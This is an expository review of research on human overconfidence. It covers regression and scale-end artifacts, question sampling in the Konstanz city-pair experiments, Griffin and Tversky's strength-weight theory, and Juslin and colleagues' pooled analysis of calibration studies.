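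A hypothetical forecaster covers 300 days. The true chance of rain is 10% on 100 of them, 50% on another 100 and 90% on the rest. The forecaster senses these chances correctly but states each one 20 points too high or too low. Any forecast that would fall below 0% or rise above 100% is set to that limit.

| Days grouped by true chance | Mean forecast | | Days grouped by forecast | Share with rain |
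|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 85% | | 70% | 70% |
| | | | 100% | 90% |

The forecaster seems underconfident in the left half of the table, giving only 85% to rain that has a 90% chance, but overconfident in the right half, where rain falls on only 90% of the days with a forecast of 100%. Statisticians call this regression. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, whichever measure the researcher groups them by.

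The right half also shows why noise is hard to separate from bias on a scale from 0% to 100%. Forecasts near both ends are too extreme, and a biased, overconfident forecaster would produce the same pattern. Juslin and colleagues warn that scale-end effects and overconfidence are perfectly confounded in this format.

Similarly, if a researcher sorts whole tests by accuracy, mean confidence on the hardest and easiest ones will lie closer to the overall average than accuracy does. Confidence and accuracy can be imperfectly correlated for two reasons. Juslin and colleagues call it "measurement regression" when luck and careless statements add noise to the observed values, and "population regression" when even the long-run values are imperfectly correlated. They read Erev and colleagues as mainly concerned with measurement error, and Dawes and Mulford (1996), in *The False Consensus Effect and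 Overconfidence*, as concerned with both kinds of regression.

### Why nearly every judge shows the effect

Merkle asked how much noise it would take to make the hard-easy effect disappear. In his model, a judge's inner confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the stated figure adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$. All the tests come from one pool of items. Mean confidence then varies less than accuracy, which guarantees the effect, as long as

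$$\sigma^2 < E[t(1-t)]$$

The right-hand side is the average variance that luck adds to a single answer. The condition can look backward, since more noise makes the effect less certain. The reason is that noise adds to the spread of confidence, and the effect is guaranteed only while that spread is smaller than the spread of accuracy. (Merkle's calculation ignores the ends of the scale, which would reduce the spread of confidence and make the effect more likely still.)

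If the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is .167. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ would exceed that only if the standard deviation were above about 41 points. Published estimates of $\sigma^2$ range from .015 to .03, or standard deviations of 12 to 17 points. Merkle also tried a more realistic two-choice test with many pure guesses and many certainties, and the right-hand side was .145. It was .089 for a test on the scale from 0% to 100% in which the judge knew most statements to be false. It fell to .03 only when the judge was nearly certain about every item, which would make the test useless for studying confidence.

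Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting pointed to four apparent exceptions, from two earlier studies, in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests. Merkle replied that two tests are too few to establish a trend, and that such a pair can easily occur within a larger set of tests in which overconfidence generally falls as the tests get easier.

Merkle concluded that we can't use the hard-easy effect to tell how good a judge is, because perfect judges and hopeless ones both show it. This is convincing if we only look at whether the effect is present, but not if we also measure its size. A perfect judge on 1,000-item tests of varying difficulty has a slope near zero, and a judge who ignores the questions has a slope of −1. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's averages come from many people answering many items, so luck in individual answers can explain only a small part of a slope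 of −0.6.

### Description or explanation

Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in Judgment*, objected that researchers who call overconfidence a regression artifact seem to be addressing a different question. Psychologists wanted to explain why people feel surer than they should, and a fact about grouping noisy data does not obviously explain that. The algebra above is open to a similar objection, because saying that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises only restates that confidence rises less than one for one with accuracy.

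Whether the objection succeeds depends on why confidence varies less than scores do. In the four-case example, the only reason is that the scores contain luck. If the same four people took a new test, those who had scored 70% would average 75%, and their apparent overconfidence would disappear. Regression therefore explains the whole pattern in this example, and no psychological explanation is needed.

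Suppose that, over thousands of questions, one person gets 60% right with an average confidence of 70%, and another gets 90% right with an average confidence of 80%. Their overconfidence scores are +10 and −10, and a new test will give the same result. Calling this regression describes the pattern but doesn't explain why two people who differ by 30 points in accuracy differ by only 10 in confidence. Juslin and colleagues accept that this would be a more genuine hard-easy effect, though they doubt that it should be called an information-processing bias.

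Merkle similarly argues that the common explanation, that people are insensitive to difficulty, merely summarizes the data if insensitivity just means that confidence varies less than accuracy. He contrasts it with the proposal that people give too little weight to the answer they did not choose, which experimenters can test, for example by directing attention to that answer.

Random error inside the judge is harder to classify. If a quiz-taker feels 70% sure and carelessly writes 80%, that is measurement error. But if a shaky memory makes the person feel 80% sure for a moment, the excess confidence is real, even though it is random. Brenner (2000), in *Should Observed Overconfidence Be Dismissed as a Statistical Artifact?*, criticized Erev and colleagues for dividing overconfidence into a true part and an artifactual part. The criticism is persuasive here because the division depends on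 a "true judgment" that nobody observes. Asking the same question repeatedly helps estimate that judgment, since averaging a person's answers cancels random error but leaves any stable bias in place. Ariely and colleagues averaged estimates in this way to look for more realistic probabilities, but the average does not show whether the errors arose in memory or in writing down the number.

### A rational judge who does not know how hard the test is

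A stable gap between confidence and accuracy can also come from sensible reasoning. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) consider someone who has just finished a quiz but has not seen the results. This person has a rough feeling about how it went and also a prior expectation about quizzes of this kind. Because the feeling may be wrong, the best estimate lies between the two:

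$$\text{expected score} = w\,m + (1-w)\,y$$

Here $m$ is the score the person expected beforehand and $y$ is the score suggested by the feeling. The weight $w$ is the variance of the error in the feeling, divided by the total variance of $y$. (The article prints a larger numerator, which would be right for estimating the average score of all quiz-takers. It also says that a person with an error-free feeling should simply believe it, and this requires the version given here.)

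Suppose the person expected 5 out of 10 and $w$ is 0.2. If the feeling after a quiz correctly suggests 9, the estimate is 8.2, and if it correctly suggests 1, the estimate is 1.8. The person underestimates the good result and overestimates the bad one, although each estimate is the best possible given what the person knows. Moore and Healy's prediction requires only that estimates fall between the prior expectation and the new evidence. They do not claim that people follow Bayes' rule exactly.

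They tested it on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-item quizzes in random order. The quizzes covered six topics, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. Students earned more if they estimated their scores accurately.

| Quiz | Actual mean score | Estimated mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
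| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Students' estimates of their scores rose by 0.88 for each additional right answer, so overconfidence fell by only about 0.12 per right answer. The hard quizzes are weak evidence for the Bayesian account in particular. Most students scored close to zero on them and had little room to underestimate themselves, so the lower limit of the scale would produce the same pattern.

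The students' estimates of others' scores provide better evidence. Someone who has just failed a quiz can infer that it was probably hard for everyone, but knows less about others' scores than about their own, so their estimates for others should stay even closer to what they expected before the quiz. People should therefore overestimate their own scores on hard quizzes while believing they did worse than others, and underestimate their scores on easy quizzes while believing they did better. Moore and Healy found this pattern. A general wish to think well of oneself would not produce it, because that wish would also raise people's opinion of their rank on hard quizzes.

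Dorst's account is broader because it does not depend on how the judge arrives at a level of confidence. People answering a test do not yet know their score, so even a rational person's confidence cannot take it into account. A researcher who learns that someone got only 60% right should therefore expect that person to look overconfident on the test, even if they were rational. Dorst proposes comparing people with a simulated rational judge who has the same share of right answers, rather than with the diagonal of the calibration plot.

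He applied this to his own data on pairs of US cities. The curves for the flawless version of Bianca deviated from the diagonal in the same direction as the participants' curves but were steeper, so the participants were not perfectly rational. Adding noise to her confidence produced a good match, but only with a standard deviation of 30 points, about twice what Juslin and colleagues estimated. The simulated tests were also rarely hard enough. Only 183 of 8 million had 51.5% correct or less, while the real hard pairs had 45.2%.

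In another model, Dorst let the evidence as a whole be more misleading on some tests than on others, as with the outdated textbook. This made very hard tests much more common, and the curves fit well with only 15 points of noise. He had not planned this comparison before seeing the data and says readers should discount it for that reason. The model also shifts much of the explanation from noise to misleading evidence, which again raises the question of which items a test contains.

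### What can raise the average

A judge can have a strong hard-easy effect and still have an average overconfidence of zero, if overconfidence on the hard tests cancels out underconfidence on the easy ones.

Luck in the scores affects the slope but not the average, because good and bad luck cancel over a large set of tests. Regression alone doesn't change the average either, since a fitted line always passes through the overall means. Both can still mislead a researcher who looks only at the tests with low scores.

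Scale-end effects raise average overconfidence on a hard test only slightly. With Juslin and colleagues' slope of −0.22 and a crossover at 75%, a two-choice test with 60% correct would show about 3 points of overconfidence. On an open-ended test, where confidence can go down to 0%, noise with a standard deviation of 14 points adds at most 5.6 points. The 30 points of noise in Dorst's simpler model would add only 12. If an AI model has an overconfidence score of 50 points on such a test, careless use of the scale is not the main reason.

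In Moore and Healy's account, average overconfidence rises when tests are harder than people expect. The students' estimates imply that they gave their prior expectations a weight of about 0.12, so a test 30 points harder than expected would produce less than 4 points of overconfidence. The effect could be larger for confidence in single answers, where people have less information than after a whole quiz.

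Noise that enters before the judge chooses an answer is different, because it can raise the average overconfidence score without causing underconfidence on other items to offset it. Suppose the evidence on a two-choice item is evenly balanced, but random noise in memory makes one answer seem 60% likely. The judge picks that answer, reports 60% confidence and is right half the time, for a score of +10. On another item, the evidence favors one answer at 90%, and the same noise makes that answer seem 80% or 100% likely, equally often. The judge picks it either way, averages 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, for a score of 0. Over an equal mix of the two items, the overconfidence score is +5.

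The more options a question has, the more likely it is that at least one will seem better than it is. If four options each have a 25% chance of being right and the judge's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the option that looks best will seem about 35% likely to be right, on average. A judge who knew about this noise could correct for it by stating less confidence, so the overconfidence is a real failure of calibration, even though it doesn't come from a preference for one's own answers.

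## Experiments that changed how questions were sampled for people

The ends of the answer scale explain only a few points of overconfidence on a hard two-choice quiz. If the choice of questions explains most of the rest, overconfidence should largely disappear when researchers draw the questions at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote in 1991 that apparently no study of confidence in general knowledge had defined a population of questions and drawn a random sample from it. They ran two experiments that sampled questions this way and proposed a theory of why the sampling should matter.

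### Probabilistic mental models

The theory describes how a person arrives at an answer and a level of confidence together. A person asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first searches memory for a direct solution. Anyone who remembers that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 people and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Allwood and Montgomery estimated in 1987 that people answer only about 19% of questions this way. Because memory can fail, some of these answers are wrong even though people are completely certain of them.

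When memory doesn't settle the matter, the person builds what the theory calls a probabilistic mental model:

1. The person places both cities in a reference class, the population that the judgment concerns. Here it might be all large German cities.
2. They think of a cue, which is a fact that tends to go with size in that reference class. One such cue is having a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top league.
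3. They check whether the cue separates the two cities. It does so only if they know that one city has a team and the other does not. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had one, so the person would try another cue, such as which city is a state capital or has a shorter code on its license plates.
4. The first cue that separates the cities decides the answer. The person's confidence is the cue validity, meaning their sense of how often the cue points to the larger city when it separates two cities at all.
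5. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and says "50%".

In 1988–89, West Germany had 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In 91% of the pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was the larger. Someone who has learned this from experience will be 91% confident whenever they rely on the football cue, and they will be right 91% of the time on a random sample of such pairs.

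In the other 9% of pairs, the same person is wrong with 91% confidence, so a test with too many of these pairs will make them look overconfident. The theory therefore predicts overconfidence on selected question sets but not on representative ones, provided that people have learned the cue validities correctly. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this assumption bold and make it only for the average of a group, in environments that people know well.

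The theory also makes a prediction about people's estimates of how many questions they got right in total. In the paper's example, one friend brings bottles of wine from his cellar, and the other tastes them and guesses where the grapes grew. The guesser can be quite sure about each bottle. But he knows that his friend sometimes picks an untypical wine to test him, so he expects to get fewer right overall than his confidence in the single bottles implies. His reference class is wines when he judges a single bottle and tests set by his friend when he estimates the total.

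People should therefore be overconfident about single answers on an ordinary quiz but correctly estimate how many they got right. On a random set of questions, their confidence in single answers should be calibrated on average, but they should underestimate how many they got right because they still expect the usual number of trick questions.

### The 1991 experiments

In the first experiment, the researchers drew 25 of the 65 cities at random and asked which city had more inhabitants in each of the 300 possible pairs. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions, stated their confidence after each one, and estimated after every 50 how many they had answered correctly.

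The second experiment used 97 new students and a new draw of 21 cities, which gave 210 pairs.

| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Students' estimate of share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected set | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 | about 51% |
| Experiment 1, representative set | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 | about 53% |
| Experiment 2, selected set | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 | 52.0% |
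| Experiment 2, representative set | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 | 63.5% |

Changing the questions reduced measured overconfidence, but warnings and rewards did not. In the first experiment, the researchers told half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, but this did not change mean confidence. They also offered half of the students 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in the group, which made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

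The representative set removed average overconfidence, but it did not make the students perfectly calibrated. When they said "100%" about a city pair, they were right 90.8% of the time. They were underconfident at the low end of the scale, which canceled the overconfidence at the high end in the average. Noisy use of a scale with fixed ends or false memories that feel certain would produce this pattern.

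The second experiment addressed several objections. The researchers told students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be correct. They also gave half of the students a scale from 0% to 100%, in case the usual minimum of 50% had forced confidence up. These students chose a confidence below 50% for only 1.1% of answers, and their overconfidence score on the selected set was 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 for students with the usual scale.

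In the second experiment, a little overconfidence remained on the city pairs, 3.7 points with the full scale, which is about three standard errors above zero. Sixty of the 97 students were overconfident on them, compared with 92 on the selected set. The paper's description of overconfidence as having "largely disappeared" is fair.

The exact size of the remaining overconfidence is also uncertain because the researchers drew individual cities at random, not pairs, so each city in the first experiment appeared in 24 questions. One city with a misleading reputation could mislead students on many questions, and adding more pairs of the same cities would not average this out. Two draws of cities are too few to distinguish overconfidence of 0 points from 3, but they are enough to show that it was well below 14 or 15.

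Participants' estimates of their total correct answers also matched the predictions. In the first experiment, students underestimated their score by about 1 question in 50 on the selected set and about 9 in 50 on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues took the accurate estimates on the selected set as evidence that people do notice how hard a test is, even when their confidence in single answers does not reflect it.

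The last column of the table makes this doubtful. Students in the first experiment guessed that they had got about half the questions right on both sets, although their true scores differed by 19 points. A habit of guessing "about half" would look accurate on a quiz where the true score was 53%. This fits the theory, in which people judge both sets by their experience of earlier quizzes, but it doesn't show that they noticed how hard each set was. In the second experiment, students' estimates were 11.5 points higher for the city pairs than for the selected set, so they noticed part of the difference.

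After the second experiment, the researchers asked students how many of their "100%" answers they thought were correct. Sixty-seven of the 97 gave a figure below 100%. In interviews, most said they had been certain of each answer and knew some must be wrong, but could not tell which ones to change. They could have lowered every "100%" to "90%", as a judge who knows the retention ratio would, but they did not consider their general expectation about the test relevant to any single answer.

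### Matching for difficulty

The two sets differed in subject as well as in sampling, so people might just be better at judging their confidence on questions about cities than on questions about Buddha or the invention of the zipper. To check this, the researchers picked 50 of the 300 city pairs, matching each to a general-knowledge question that the same share of students had answered correctly. The calibration curve for this subset showed the same overconfidence as the curve for general knowledge.

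This matching itself selects questions by errors. To lower accuracy on city pairs from 71.7% to about 52.9%, the researchers had to favor pairs that students had got wrong, and they then plotted those same answers. The implied retention ratio is 0.44. Students would have looked overconfident on the subset unless their confidence had also fallen by 19 points.

Chance errors explain little of this. With 80 students answering each question, luck typically moves the share of right answers by 5 or 6 points, so most of the pairs in the subset must have been consistently hard for students like these. Another group at Konstanz would probably have done badly on the same pairs.

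The matched subset shows that the subject matter did not cause the curve and that selecting questions by errors is enough to produce it. It doesn't show that the writers of the general-knowledge questions selected them this way. The result would be the same if hard questions caused overconfidence however they were chosen.

We can also apply the selection formula to the two full sets. When students were 100% confident, they were right on 90.8% of the city pairs and 72.4% of the general-knowledge questions. These are odds of 9.9 to 1 and 2.6 to 1, which give a retention ratio of 0.27. For answers at all confidence levels combined, the ratio is 0.44 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second.

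If the question writers had favored wrong answers regardless of confidence, the ratio at full confidence would equal the overall ratio of 0.44. Accuracy at full confidence would then have fallen from 90.8% to about 81%. It fell to 72.4%, so a single ratio accounts for only about half of the drop.

The comparison is rough because the questions about Buddha and zippers did not come from a pool of German city pairs. The population they came from is unknown, as is the students' calibration on it. The published totals also imply that students gave only about 560 answers with full confidence in the selected set, spread over 50 questions, so a few very misleading questions could account for much of the extra drop.

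### Questions that other people chose

In a more direct test, Juslin (1994) asked one group of people to pick items that would be a good test of other people's knowledge, and drew another set at random from the reference class. Koriat (2017) reports in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items that Tend to Produce Mostly Wrong Answers?* that people who answered the selected items were strongly overconfident, while those who answered the random items were not overconfident.

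One important advantage of this design over the 1991 comparison is that the researcher defined the population from which both the chosen and the random items came. The design also resembles how people make quizzes. The selectors were only trying to write a reasonable test, but their choices still produced strong overconfidence in the people who took it.

It is less obvious how the selectors chose such questions. They would need some sense of which questions mislead people. If they have it, quiz-takers might too, and could lower their confidence on those questions. Koriat tested whether quiz-takers can do this. Fifty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about the positions of cities, such as whether Toronto or Venice lies farther north. Most students chose the wrong answer on 17 of the questions.

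Koriat then told the students that some of the questions had misled most people and asked them to say which. They picked 46% of the misleading questions and 47% of the others. Another 23 students, who saw the correct answers before choosing, picked 61% of the misleading questions and 42% of the others. Students also couldn't identify the misleading pairs in picture tasks, where they judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Telling them that exactly half of the pairs were misleading did not help.

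Question writers therefore differ from quiz-takers mainly in knowing the answer. A writer who is surprised to learn that Venice is farther north than Toronto has found a misleading question without needing a theory of what misleads people.

Some trick questions are easier to recognize than others. Koriat gave 22 students up to 20 seconds to judge problems such as one about a frog in a thirty-meter well that climbs two meters each day and slides back one meter each night. Without being told any answers, they identified 45% of the trick problems as misleading and wrongly suspected 20% of the ordinary ones. Koriat attributes the wrong answer to the frog problem to a hasty shortcut, which a careful person can notice, whereas the wrong answer about Toronto comes from the same sort of knowledge that usually gives the right one.

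Misleading questions can also reverse the link between confidence and accuracy. On the geography questions that most students got right, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not (68.8% against 66.3%). On the questions that most got wrong, those who answered incorrectly were more confident (69.7% against 66.5%). *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports this reversal across 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several fields. People seem to be more confident in answers that more people would give, whether or not those answers are correct.

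Koriat concludes that people's well-known ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones also depends on the questions. For most questions that people meet in life, the most popular answer is the correct one. People will therefore look good at this on a random sample of questions, but on a set of misleading ones they will look more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

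The selection formula assumes that a test maker does not favor confident errors over hesitant ones. A test maker who prefers items that most people get wrong will violate that assumption, even without looking at anyone's confidence, because people are more confident in their errors on those items than in their errors on others. Accuracy should then fall more at the top of the confidence scale than a single retention ratio predicts, as it did in the 1991 data. The effect may be modest, since the geography students' confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only about 3 points.

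### Griffin and Tversky's reply

In both 1991 experiments, the representative set was also much easier. The hard-easy effect would predict less overconfidence on a set where people answered 72% correctly than on one where they answered 53% correctly, however the questions were chosen. Griffin and Tversky (1992) raised this objection in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. They had people compare randomly paired US states and found that people were still overconfident on hard topics.

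They also had a psychological theory that predated the 1991 paper. Tversky (1990) described it in *Decision Under Conflict*, a January 1990 report to the US Air Force, which had funded the work. The report distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the letter praises the candidate, and weight is how far the writer can be trusted. In an experiment, strength is the size of the effect, and weight is the size of the sample. The theory holds that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when modest evidence has a lot.

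Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone must judge from a few tosses whether that side is heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it is by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 tosses are therefore equally good evidence, and both make it 77% likely that the coin favors heads. A person who goes by the proportion of heads will be too confident in the first case, saying something like 90%, and not confident enough in the second, saying something like 60%. Tversky reports that people erred in these directions in experiments with random samples.

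The theory also offers a psychological explanation for why people revise their opinions cautiously but are overconfident in their quiz answers, a conflict that Erev and colleagues attributed to regression. The opinion studies typically gave people large samples of moderate strength, and the theory predicts underconfidence for such samples.

A hard quiz topic would be one where people have strong impressions that barely predict the right answer. For example, someone may feel sure which of two US states ranks higher on some statistic because they have a vivid picture of each state, even though such pictures hardly predict the statistic. The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts that this person would have learned from experience that the cue is weak, and would report 55% confidence. Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts much higher confidence, on random pairs of states as well as selected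 ones.

Tversky also cites a study in which people predicted moves in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. They were overconfident about the choices of a person they had met briefly, and slightly underconfident about their own. The experimenters could not have picked these items for their surprising answers, because nobody had made the choices yet.

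Both theories can be defended against contrary results. Tversky concedes that in many real problems, evidence cannot readily be divided into strength and weight. If researchers decide that the evidence on a topic had little weight only after seeing that people scored badly on it, no result could contradict the theory. Gigerenzer and colleagues said that overconfidence could come from selected questions or from badly learned cues. Their theory is therefore compatible with overconfidence on random pairs of states if people have never learned which facts about states go together. But that overconfidence would be the judge's own error, so Griffin and Tversky's result counts against the stronger claim that the choice of questions explains all overconfidence.

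The strength of the evidence from hard topics depends on why the topics were hard. A person may be calibrated across all possible questions about US states, yet overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. A researcher who chooses a topic because people do badly on it will tend to find one where the usual cues fail. Drawing random pairs within that topic does not correct for this, because the topic itself was selected by people's errors, just as individual questions can be. But if people could tell in advance that they knew little about the topic, they should have lowered their confidence, and the way the topic was sampled does not excuse their overconfidence.

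### Kahneman and Tversky's defense

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) answered Gigerenzer's criticism of research on mental biases, including overconfidence. They accepted that deliberately choosing difficult or surprising items can produce spurious overconfidence, but denied that random sampling generally eliminates overconfidence. In their account, the random sets that showed no overconfidence were relatively easy, and studies with slightly harder random items, including Griffin and Tversky's, found substantial overconfidence. They concluded that difficulty was the main influence on overconfidence, though not the only one. Harvey (1997) likewise judged that some overconfidence remains after researchers deal with unrepresentative questions.

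They also pointed to overconfident predictions of recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody selects the items based on their answers. But Gigerenzer and colleagues had drawn on a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, in which people were less overconfident about upcoming basketball games than about general-knowledge questions, even though they got fewer of the games right. Researchers may also choose to study forecasts in a field because some of its forecasts have failed.

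Another of their objections is harder to answer. They asked what a representative set of questions about geography, politics or baseball would be, and how anyone would construct one. Even for German cities, where this seems straightforward, the researchers had to choose a minimum population of 100,000. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports that the validity of one of twelve cues dropped from 77% to 0% as the minimum varied across four values. A person who had learned the validity of such a cue perfectly from one set of cities could be badly calibrated on a random sample from another.

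The two sides agreed more about estimates of total correct answers than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky had long distinguished an "inside view", which looks at the details of a case, from an "outside view", which treats it as one of many similar cases. They noted that May had found the same gap between people's confidence in individual answers and their estimates of the total in 1987, before the Konstanz experiments. May's students got 72% of their answers right and were 81% confident on average, but thought they had got only 63% right.

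Researchers disagreed about whether overconfidence in single answers is an error at all. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that some statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency. Under that definition, the probability that a particular answer is correct has no meaning, so a confidence of 90% cannot violate the laws of probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters usually tell people to make their confidence match their accuracy, and that people rely on such numbers. If a surgeon is 99% sure of a full recovery, the patient has reason to be upset on learning that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when that confident. This reply is convincing, and it also applies to the second Konstanz experiment, where the instructions asked people to match their confidence to their accuracy.

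### Separating sampling from difficulty

To tell whether sampling or difficulty explains the 1991 result, researchers need two sets of questions that are sampled in the same way but differ in difficulty. Overconfidence should be near zero on both sets if sampling is the cause, and much higher on the harder set if difficulty is. Hoffrage, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, tried this in the years around its publication, but the article about it did not appear until 2011.

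The first attempt compared German cities with American ones. Hoffrage took the 75 largest cities in each country and drew 100 pairs from each list, using the same population ranks for both. Fifty-six participants, mainly students in Konstanz, answered all 200. Hoffrage expected them to do much worse on the American cities, but they got 75.7% of the German pairs right and 76.0% of the American ones, so the sets did not differ in difficulty and the test failed.

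A colleague, Anton Kühberger, suggested that this was because the participants had never heard of many of the American cities. A city that a German student has not heard of is usually smaller than one they have, so not recognizing a name was a useful cue. This idea became known as the recognition heuristic.

In the failed experiment, participants were 79.5% confident about the German pairs and 72.3% confident about the American ones, which made them overconfident by 3.8 points on the German pairs and underconfident by 3.7 points on the American ones. Of the 56 participants, 48 had a higher overconfidence score on the German cities. Sampling and difficulty were the same for both sets, so neither can explain the 7.5-point difference. Participants seem to have underestimated how useful recognizing a city's name was as a cue, which goes against the assumption that people know how good their cues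 are.

In the second attempt, Hoffrage used a list of 286 famous people to write 100 questions about which of two people was born earlier and 100 about which of them lived longer. The first kind is much easier, because someone can tell that Plato was born before Einstein without knowing how old either was when he died. One hundred students in Salzburg answered both sets.

| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
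|---|---|---|---|
| Who was born earlier? | 73.5% | 76.8% | +3.3 |
| Who lived longer? | 57.1% | 62.3% | +5.2 |

This time the sets differed in difficulty by 16 points, but overconfidence differed by only 1.9 points. The slope was about −0.12, compared with about −0.6 in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. Juslin and colleagues estimated that noise at the ends of the scale would by itself produce a difference of 3.6 points between sets like these, so no further effect of difficulty is needed to explain the data.

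The students' confidence fell by 14.5 points when the questions became harder, nearly as much as calibration required. They evidently recognized that guessing how long someone lived is harder than knowing roughly when that person was born. This result is good evidence that a question set can be as hard as a typical quiz without producing the typical overconfidence, and it weakens the objection that the 1991 city pairs were just easier. It does not explain why random pairs of US states gave a different result, and a single pair of topics is not enough to tell which result is more common. Juslin and colleagues later addressed that question by pooling many such experiments.

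## Reviews that pooled the human studies

The Konstanz experiments compared one random set of questions with one selected set, and the random set was also easier. Researchers can separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty by comparing many sets, because some random sets are hard and some selected sets are easy. In their 2000 review, Juslin and colleagues collected the results available to them in June 1998 and compared the two ways of sampling across 130 separate groups of participants.

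### Which studies they pooled

The reviewers included only two-choice questions with confidence stated from 50% to 100%. The questions had to test general knowledge, on subjects in which the participants had no extensive professional experience. The reviewers left out results significantly changed by an experimental treatment, such as an attempt to reduce overconfidence or alter people's mood. They also needed the accuracy and overconfidence scores, or enough information to calculate them.

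A set of questions counted as representative only if the researchers reported defining a population, such as all the countries of the world, and drawing from it at random. Every other set counted as selected, even if the researchers did not describe how they chose the questions. Some of these sets may have been close to random, which would make the measured difference between selected and representative sets too small.

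| | Selected sets (95) | Representative sets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% (±1) | 73% (±2) |
| Correct | 64% (±2) | 72% (±2) |
| Overconfidence score | +9 (±2) | +1 (±2) |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 (±1) | 3 (±1) |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. People were equally confident on selected and representative sets, but their accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected ones. The theory of probabilistic mental models predicts this pattern. The last row shows that the low average for representative sets did not come from large positive and negative scores canceling out.

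If people would have got 72% right on the wider populations of questions that the selected quizzes were drawn from, their 64% accuracy on the quizzes implies a retention ratio of about 0.69. This selection is much milder than in the first Konstanz experiment, where the ratio was 0.44. It would lower a calibrated person's mean confidence by only about one point, too little for the review to detect, so the selection formula is also consistent with the equal confidence in the two columns. The ratio is only a rough average, because nobody knows how people would have done on most of those populations.

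### Equally hard sets

Griffin and Tversky's objection about difficulty also applies to these averages. People got less than 70% right on 64 of the 95 selected sets, but on only 12 of the 35 representative ones. Juslin and colleagues therefore matched each of those 12 representative sets with every selected set that had the same proportion correct to two decimal places. This gave them 29 selected sets, and average accuracy was 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was +10 on the selected sets and +5 on the representative ones, each with an interval of ±2.

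The selected and representative sets were equally hard, so the 5-point difference is evidence that the way researchers sample questions affects overconfidence separately from difficulty. Judging from the scores, people were about 75% confident on the hard selected sets and 70% confident on the hard representative ones. People seem to have noticed some of the difficulty of the representative sets and lowered their confidence below the usual 73%. They didn't lower it on the selected sets, which is what we would expect if those sets were hard because they contained misleading questions.

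The other 5 points support Griffin and Tversky, because people remained overconfident on hard questions that researchers had drawn at random. In this comparison, how the questions were sampled accounts for about half of the overconfidence on the hard selected sets. The rest need not be a bias. With the noise that Juslin and colleagues estimated, the ends of the scale alone would produce about 2 points of overconfidence at 65% correct.

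Luck probably also accounts for some of the overconfidence in the 12 representative sets. An accuracy of 65% is about average for selected sets but 7 points below average for representative ones. Some of the 12 will have had low accuracy partly because they happened to include too many misleading questions, which would also raise their overconfidence scores. Juslin and colleagues pointed out that such errors would shrink the difference they found, but they expected the errors to be small because each result came from a whole study.

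### Correcting the slope

The hard-easy effect was also clear in the representative sets, whose questions were randomly sampled. For each additional point of accuracy, overconfidence fell by 0.72 points across the selected sets and by 0.53 across the representative ones. The fitted lines predict overconfidence of +20 for selected sets and +12 for representative ones at 50% correct, and −17 and −14 at 100% correct.

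Members of the same laboratory in Uppsala had already acknowledged that the original theory of probabilistic mental models does not predict a hard-easy effect on randomly sampled questions. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997), in *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, reviewed 25 of the laboratory's tasks that used random sampling. Overconfidence was close to zero on most topics, but there was a moderate hard-easy effect across them. They proposed that this effect comes from two kinds of random error, one because people learn how good their cues are from limited experience, and the other because people do not state their confidence exactly.

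For the 2000 review, Juslin and colleagues had the raw answers for 17 of the representative sets, all from their own laboratory, and used them to correct the slope for scale-end effects and for luck. They corrected for luck with a method that Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, had introduced:

1. Divide the questions in each set into two halves.
2. Use one half to measure how hard the set is, by the proportion correct.
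3. Use the other half to measure overconfidence.
4. Repeat the analysis with the halves swapped.

If the half used to measure difficulty happens to contain too many misleading questions, the set still looks harder. But the overconfidence score comes from the other half, which is not expected to be unusually misleading.

| Correction | Slope of overconfidence against accuracy | 95% interval | Share of variance explained |
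|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 | ±0.31 | 31% |
| Luck in the score | −0.42 | ±0.27 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 | 6% |

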